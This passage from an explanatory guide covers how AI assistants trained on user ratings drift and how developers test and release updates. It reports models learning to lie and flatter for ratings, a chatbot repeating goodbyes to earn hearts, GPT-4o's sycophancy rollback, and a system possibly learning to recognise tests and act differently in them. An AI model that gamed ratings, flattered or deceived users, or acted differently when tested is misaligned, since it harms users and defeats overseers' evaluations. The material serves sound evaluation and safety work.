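All the users were simulated, and the researchers designed the simulation so that the recommender could gain from changing them. Real users' true preferences aren't recorded anywhere, so a developer can check the model's predictions of what people choose but not its estimates of what they prefer. Random recommendations are also a questionable stand-in for natural change. Customers who stay on the January version give the shop a better baseline, because it can observe them directly.

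### Shorter optimisation horizons

The simplest practical measure is to train each reply on its immediate rating, so the learner gains nothing from making the customer easier to please next month. This removes strategies that need many steps or whose benefits come too late to count. In the recommender experiments by Carroll and colleagues, the unpenalised short-horizon system shifted users' preferences less than the long-horizon one.

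However, a short horizon doesn't prevent influence that is rewarded immediately. Williams and colleagues trained language models that learned to lie and flatter over just one or two turns. They also tried horizons of up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harm, which they attribute to unstable training.

A short horizon can also miss the harm that influence causes later. YouTube considered longer horizons partly to discourage clickbait, whose harm appears only when users lose trust. Useful influence also needs a long horizon, since training a tutor only on immediate approval does little to encourage difficult exercises.

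Customers' expectations can also shift between rounds of retraining, as in the earlier example of ever longer replies, so the developer has to watch for this regardless of the horizon used within each round.

### Feedback after the consequences are known

People who rate a conversation as soon as it ends have to guess how useful it will be, and the learner can influence that guess. A shop's assistant that promises delivery tomorrow may get a thumbs up whether or not the parcel comes. If the shop asks for the rating two days later, the customer knows whether the parcel came, and a false promise no longer helps the assistant's rating.

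*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of this idea that doesn't require waiting. After each conversation, a language model simulates the user's decision and its outcome, and the evaluator sees these before giving feedback. The simulation may be wrong, but the assistant has no incentive to distort its claims if the simulation doesn't use them to determine the outcome.

In their shopping task, a customer needed a product with a certain feature, such as 8K resolution, and only the assistant could see the product details. The customer's utility was 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying an unsuitable product, and, for buying a suitable one, the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. When a Llama 2 model trained on immediate feedback from a simulated customer, its ratings rose while true utility fell below zero. When it trained on feedback given with simulated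 hindsight, both ratings and true utility rose.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one of two trained versions of Llama 3:

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

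The immediate ratings were almost identical, so they would not have revealed that one assistant was misleading its customers. The differences in the other three measures were statistically significant. These results are strong evidence for hindsight feedback when a decision soon has a clear outcome. The study covered only ten shopping scenarios, and the assistants' replies to participants' questions were pre-generated. Liang and colleagues note that simple simulations may not capture long chains of causes and effects.

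Hindsight corrects false beliefs about an outcome, but it doesn't undo the learner's changes to a person's wishes. The customer in the ten-step example would know exactly what she had received and would still rate the persuasion highly. Hindsight feedback is close to final reward, one of the eight objectives, and carries the same risk. For late parcels, the shop could ask for ratings after the promised delivery date and compare customers' expectations with those of the group on the January version.

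### Feedback from people outside the conversation

The shop can also pay annotators to rate conversations they took no part in. According to Williams and colleagues, the learner usually knows nothing about the annotator who will rate it, so it can't tailor its behaviour to that person's weaknesses and can exploit only those that many annotators share. This protection disappears if the annotators talk to the learner, because their messages reveal something about them.

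Outside reviewers can be misled by the same false booking confirmation as the user unless the shop also shows them the system's records. Filtering by a language model, another form of outside feedback, led to subtler manipulation in the booking setting. Han and colleagues trained on users' reactions because expert annotators may not share ordinary users' priorities. The shop could use customer ratings for tone and length, and have reviewers with access to order records check whether the replies were true. It should give those reviewers some highly rated conversations with unusually dependent or distressed customers, since a random sample would contain few of them.

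### Influence that people want

Preventing all influence on users would rule out many useful applications. Carroll and colleagues point out that the main purpose of a teaching assistant or a therapy chatbot may be to change its user. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) goes further and argues that influence on preferences is neither bad nor avoidable. On this view, developers should decide how to evaluate changes in people's preferences instead of trying to keep them fixed.

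Developers also influence their raters on purpose. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tested whether training people or rewording the question would make their labels fit the mathematical model the learner assumes. Rewording the question improved the fit in one condition compared with a control group and worsened it in another. The shop's guidelines and training for reviewers have a similar aim. Such influence is usually acceptable because the shop chooses the change and the reviewers know about it, whereas a learner that trains on ratings may change people in ways nobody has chosen.

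Some influence is welcome, so the shop needs a way to judge particular cases. Suppose the assistant starts explaining how to read the courier's tracking page, and customers come to prefer a link to the page over a written summary. The shop can describe this change both to customers who have received the explanations and to customers on the January version, who have not. If both groups consider it an improvement, the change comes close to meeting the standard of unambiguous desirability. If only the customers who have already changed approve, as with those who no longer expect a delivery date, the influence may have caused their approval, and the shop should not use that approval as a reward.

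## Testing the method and deciding whether to release an update

After choosing a method for handling drift, a developer needs to know whether it would have followed the teacher's past changes and whether the new version it produced should replace the one in service. The developer can answer the first question with stored feedback. Answering the second also requires testing with live users, whose approval can be misleading.

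### Testing on the following week

The basic test recreates the conditions the developer faces after deployment. The developer trains a model on all feedback through week k, tests it on the labels from week k + 1, then adds that week to the training data and repeats the process. *Adaptation Strategies for Automated Machine Learning on Evolving Data* (2020) calls this data-chunk evaluation.

Each round may use only labels that had arrived by the end of week k. If a customer rates a week-10 reply in week 12, the rating has to stay out of the training data until then. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (2024) describes how to do this by holding observations in a buffer until their labels arrive.

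Developers often set aside a random part of their data for testing instead. This hides drift because the test set has the same mix of old and new standards as the training set. In the earlier example of 100 weeks of labels, 80% of choices favoured brief replies until the last 20 weeks, when 80% favoured thorough ones.

| What the model predicts | Accuracy on a random test set | Accuracy on next week's labels |
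|---|---|---|
| Reviewers prefer brief replies | 68% | 20% |
| Reviewers prefer thorough replies | 32% | 80% |

The random split favours the model that is wrong about every current preference.

Real datasets show smaller effects in the same direction. In *Wild-Time* (2022), a model that classified satellite images averaged 57.8% accuracy when training and test images came from the same mix of years, but 54.1% when all the test images were more recent. *TabReD* (2024) found that XGBoost, a popular method based on decision trees, had a smaller lead when the test data came from a later period. A random split can therefore affect which method looks best.

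For choosing settings, as opposed to final testing, *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) found that random splits worked better than chronological ones on tabular data. One possible reason it examines is that a chronological split keeps the most recent examples out of training. The shop can avoid this loss by choosing its discount factor first and then retraining on everything up to week k, but it still has to run the final test on data from week k + 1.

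### Average score and recovery time

A method for handling drift should beat three simpler ones on the same labels: a frozen model, retraining with equal weights, and plain online learning. The team should run all four itself, because published scores are hard to compare. Haug, Tramountani and Kasneci (2022), in *Standardized Evaluation of Machine Learning Methods for Evolving Data Streams*, found that five papers reported accuracies from 67% to 80% for the same algorithm on the same dataset.

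They also propose measuring how long a method takes to recover. If a known change happens at time t_d, the restoration time is

$$\min\Big\{t\ge t_d:\; L_t\le \frac{1}{W}\sum_{w=1}^{W}L_{t_d-w}\Big\}-t_d,$$

where L_t is the loss at time t and W is the number of steps before the change that serve as a baseline. In words, it is the time until the method does as well as it did on average before the change.

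For example, suppose reviewers label 100 pairs a week, each with one brief and one thorough reply. They prefer brief replies 80% of the time for 40 weeks and thorough ones 80% of the time from week 41. The shop tests each method on weeks 21 to 60. Ignoring noise in the labels, the results are:

| Method | Average accuracy | Weeks of wrong predictions after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen after week 20 | 50% | All 20 |
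| Retraining with equal weights | 50% | All 20 |
| Discount factor of 0.95 per week | 60.5% | 13 |
| Discount factor of 0.8 per week | 74% | 4 |
| Plain online learning, step size 0.01 | 78.5% | 1 |

The average depends heavily on how much of the test follows the change. If the test had covered 35 weeks before the change and five after it, a frozen model would have averaged 72.5% and the method with a factor of 0.8 would have averaged 74%. It would be hard to tell from that 1.5-point gap that one method had recovered and the other never would.

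Plain online learning does best here because the topic is busy and the preference is strong. On a topic with five labels a week, it would take about 14 weeks to catch up at the same step size. When two replies are almost equally good, noise would often make it choose the worse one. A more elaborate method is worth using only if it does better in these cases, so the shop should report results by topic as well as overall.

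The definition of restoration time has two weaknesses. One lucky week can count as a recovery, so the shop might require two good weeks in a row. And if reviewers agree with each other less after the change, methods may never regain their old scores. *Employing chunk size adaptation to overcome concept drift* (2021) describes a measure by Shaker and Hüllermeier that solves the second problem. It counts a method as recovered once the method reaches 95% of the performance possible on data that reflects only the new standard.

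Both measures require the date of the change, and Haug and colleagues point out that few real datasets include it. The shop knows when it changed its written rules. To test other kinds of change, it can reverse the labels on one topic from a chosen date and see how each method performs, although real changes are rarely so neat.

There is some evidence that models trained on real people's answers go out of date quickly. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each person completed three to five sessions of 60 choices over up to two weeks. When the same choice came up again, people changed their answer about 6–20% of the time on average. The researchers trained a model on each person's answers from one session and tested it on that person's later sessions.

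For the 153 least stable participants, model errors increased in three of four tests as the participants made more choices after training. Constant random error would make a model inaccurate but not steadily worse, so their answers were changing in some way. Their moral views or level of attention may have shifted, but the choices alone don't show which. Keswani and colleagues did not test whether discounting or any other method would have reduced the errors.

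### Whether offline scores predict live results

Week-ahead accuracy measures how well a model predicts the labels given to replies from the version in service. A new version will reply differently, so the shop also needs to estimate how people will react to its replies.

Han and colleagues tested this at Meta by using the reward model they had trained to predict heart reactions to score ten earlier versions of the chatbot on their replies to the same 10,000 prompts. They then compared each version's average score with the change in the rate of hearts it had produced in live tests. The correlation was 0.95. Because there were only ten versions, the 95% interval is wide, from about 0.80 to 0.99, but even 0.80 is a strong correlation.

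None of those ten versions had trained directly on hearts. The two that did show what happens when the learner optimises the score used to judge it:

| Weight on hearts in training | Change in offline heart score | Change in live heart rate | Replies containing "bye" | Violations in safety tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% | 11.4% |
| 0.1 | +18% | +9.7% | 2.0% | 12.8% |
| 0.3 | +33% | +28% | 2.8% | 12.7% |

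The offline score predicted the direction of both changes but overestimated their size. However, the two scales are not strictly comparable, because Han and colleagues had raised the share of hearts in the reward model's training data.

People often leave a heart at the end of a conversation. In the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. Both new versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and the version with the higher weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user whose messages made no sense.

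Han and colleagues suggest using the heart score to block releases that would make users less satisfied, alongside checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety. The other checks are essential because the version that kept saying goodbye would have passed on the heart score alone.

The live effect of the lower weight is also less certain than its 95% interval of 0.7% to 18.7% suggests. The calculation treats a million prompts per version as independent, but the researchers assigned users, not prompts, to versions, and one enthusiastic user can leave many hearts. If correlation between prompts from the same user raised the variance by a fifth, the result would no longer be statistically significant.

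### How traffic limits the pace of updates

For an A/B test, the number of rated conversations that the shop needs for each version is roughly

$$n=\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\text{power}})^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2},$$

where p₁ and p₂ are the two satisfaction rates. For a test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the two z values are 1.96 and 0.84.

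Suppose 60% of rated conversations are satisfactory and the shop hopes for 62%. It then needs about 9,300 rated conversations for each version. With 500 a day in total, this takes 37 days, or more than five weeks. Larger improvements take much less time to detect:

| Change in satisfaction | Conversations per version | Time at 500 a day in total |
|---|---|---|
| 60% to 61% | 37,500 | 5 months |
| 60% to 62% | 9,300 | 37 days |
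| 60% to 65% | 1,500 | 6 days |
| 60% to 70% | 350 | 1.5 days |

If the shop released a new version every day, each test would have 250 conversations per version and could reliably detect only a difference of about 12 points. Few updates make that much difference. A possible exception is an update to a Tencent code-completion model, which was trained on developers' corrections. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that acceptance of the model's suggestions rose from 25.7% to 35.7% after the update. Detecting that change would take about 330 suggestions per version.

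The shop can't save time by checking the results every day and stopping when they become significant. With ten evenly spaced checks at the 5% level, it would find a significant difference between two identical versions about 19% of the time. A simple correction for ten checks is to require significance at the 0.5% level each time.

Blind comparisons are faster. If reviewers see both versions' replies to the same questions, about 780 comparisons are enough to distinguish a version they prefer 55% of the time from an equal one. But the reviewers may miss the same problems as the people who supplied the training labels.

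### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, after it passed the company's release tests, but withdrew it within days. The update had made the model noticeably more sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

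The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. In a more detailed explanation on 2 May, it said the update had combined several changes, including ones intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One of these changes added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

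OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes, including the use of ratings, had each looked beneficial individually but may together have tipped the model towards sycophancy. It believes that they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that user feedback can favour agreeable replies, "likely amplifying the shift". OpenAI published no results for versions trained without the new reward, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed.

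OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and no release test measured it. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later described this decision as "the wrong call".

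The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it used some of the same signals as training. OpenAI's tests compare thumbs ratings, choices between replies and patterns of use. If a model learns to earn thumbs up by flattering people, the flattery will look like an improvement in a test based on thumbs up.

Measuring over a longer period might not have helped. According to The Decoder's summary of a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), the version won its A/B tests because users came back more often, and the team responsible for the model's tone warned that it was too sycophantic. This warning is more explicit than the one in OpenAI's account.

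OpenAI then changed its release rules. Behaviour problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality can now block a release, even when the evidence for them is only qualitative and A/B results look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some versions early, and list known limitations when it announces an update.

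### Measurements of sycophancy since then

An independent audit, *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), found that ChatGPT-5 was better than the earlier ChatGPT-4o but still sycophantic. Another language model played a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas in 56 conversations of 20 turns each, and two research assistants graded every reply. In the ordinary chat interface, ChatGPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour per turn as ChatGPT-5, counting sycophancy, escalation, support for delusions and harmful advice. ChatGPT-5 still rarely pushed back. The audit took place after the April rollback, so it doesn't measure the withdrawn update.

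The results also depended on how the researchers accessed the model. ChatGPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly through the programming interface (API), which most researchers use for testing, as in the chat window. The same API endpoint also gave opposite results when they retested it two months later. The shop should therefore test the complete system its customers use, including the system prompt and filters, and record the exact version.

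Developers now publish their own measurements. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's automated audit, Claude Opus 5.5 had an average sycophancy score of 1.60 on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 1.77 for Opus 5. Each average covers about 4,000 investigations, but the published figures have no margins of error.

A low score can also mean that a model changes its answers too rarely. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models which deferred less to users also tended to revise their answers less when they had good reason to. A release test should therefore include both users who merely insist and users who give good reasons. The shop's assistant should keep to the 14-day returns period when a customer insists on 30 days, but change its answer when she shows that the goods were faulty.

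### A release procedure for the shop

The shop should write down its rules before it sees any results, because a popular update is hard to reject afterwards. An example might look like this:

| Stage | Check | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Reviewers relabel the anchor set | If agreement has fallen, find the cause before using the new labels |
| Before release | 3,000 fixed prompts that test safeguards | Reject the version if it reveals another customer's data even once |
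| Before release | 780 blind comparisons and a day of hands-on testing | Reject it if it loses significantly, or if a tester's concern remains unresolved |
| Release to 5% of customers for three days | Ratings and complaints | Roll back if satisfaction is below 45% |
| Release to half of customers for five weeks | Ratings, repeat contacts and refunds | Roll back if any of them becomes significantly worse |
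| At all times | 5% of customers stay on the January version | Investigate if the gap between them and the others narrows or reverses |

The shop can add new safeguard prompts, but it has to keep the existing ones the same from one release to the next so that results are comparable. Even if the assistant passes all 3,000 prompts drawn at random from the relevant kinds of question, its true failure rate on such questions could be as high as about 0.1%, at 95% confidence. With 300 prompts, it could be as high as about 1%.

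The 5% stage catches only large drops in satisfaction, because it collects only about 75 ratings in three days. If satisfaction has fallen from 60% to 40%, the trigger fires about 80% of the time, and if nothing has changed, it fires about 0.3% of the time. Detecting a fall to 55% at this stage would take about a month. The shop therefore moves next to half of its customers, although this exposes more people if the version is bad. The shop also needs an automatic check on every conversation for serious errors, since an error that happens once in 10,000 conversations would probably not appear in the first 1,000.

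Measuring delayed outcomes helps catch replies that please customers only at first, such as those that promise false delivery dates. The shop counts repeat contacts within 14 days, so it has to wait two weeks after the last conversation in the test. It should not also use these counts as a training reward, because that would make them less useful as an independent check.

The 5% of customers on the January version make it possible to detect small losses that accumulate over many releases. If each of 20 releases lowered satisfaction by half a point, no single test would be likely to detect the drop, but a comparison with the January version would reveal the total loss of ten points within about eight days. The group is too small for judging single releases, because detecting a difference of two points would take more than six months.

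To be able to roll back an update, the shop has to keep the old weights, reward model, system prompt and policy documents together, and practise restoring them. It should also exclude customers' ratings of the withdrawn version from later training. If that version got good ratings by flattering customers, training on those ratings would teach the next version to do the same.

Withdrawing a version can be unpopular. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) recounts how OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, restored it after users objected, and retired it in February 2026. Such objections are evidence that users are attached to a model, but not necessarily that it served them well. A rule written in advance makes it easier to act on other evidence.

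### Do evaluations expire when a system keeps learning?

All these checks examine one version of the assistant. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues that the results stop being valid if the system continues to change, because after months of learning, users are interacting with different weights from those tested. In one of its examples, a coding assistant refuses a risky request and the user explains that she is a security professional. Most people who say this are telling the truth, so training on their satisfaction gradually makes the assistant refuse less. The original test of its refusals then no longer describes how it behaves, even though nobody attacked it.

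Testing continuously doesn't fully solve this. If test conversations enter the training data, the system may learn to recognise tests and behave more cautiously in them. The shop can exclude its own test conversations from training, but if an outside evaluator poses as a customer, the shop can exclude those conversations only if the evaluator identifies them afterwards.

A developer can retrain in rounds, so that each version stays fixed during testing and the results apply until the next release. Cursor does this with rounds of only a few hours, running a set of tests before each release. But tests that take longer than a round, such as a five-week A/B test or an outside audit, will produce results for a version that is no longer in service unless the developer makes the rounds longer.

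The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also proposes limits on how far a system may move from the version that evaluators tested, with a new evaluation if it goes further. The mathematics shows how tight such a limit has to be. Let p be the tested version's failure rate on a set of prompts and q the new version's. If the KL divergence of the new version from the tested one averages δ on those prompts, then q must satisfy

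$$q\log\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}\;\le\;\delta,$$

because sorting replies into failures and successes can't increase the divergence. Suppose the tested version fails 0.1% of the time. With δ = 0.02 nats, the new version could fail up to about 1.2% of the time. With δ = 0.0002, it could fail at most about 0.17% of the time. The limit therefore has to be much stricter for safeguards than for tone, and it guarantees nothing about new kinds of prompt.

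Other proposals include detailed logs of what the system learned, separate components for safety behaviour and for learning, and continuous monitoring by regulators. Logs are practical now and would help the shop trace a fault to a particular batch of feedback. Separation is harder because training one set of weights can change behaviour that depends on another. Developers could also check after every update whether the internal mechanisms behind refusals still exist. This could reveal damage before it affects behaviour, but the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative acknowledges that nobody yet has mature tools for tracking them through training.

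An evaluation can become outdated even if the weights are frozen. If the shop starts selling medicines, customers will ask questions that its tests never covered, and if the returns period changes, a reply that passed in April may be wrong in May. The shop should therefore give every evaluation both an expiry date and a limit on how much the model may change, and repeat the evaluation at whichever comes first.
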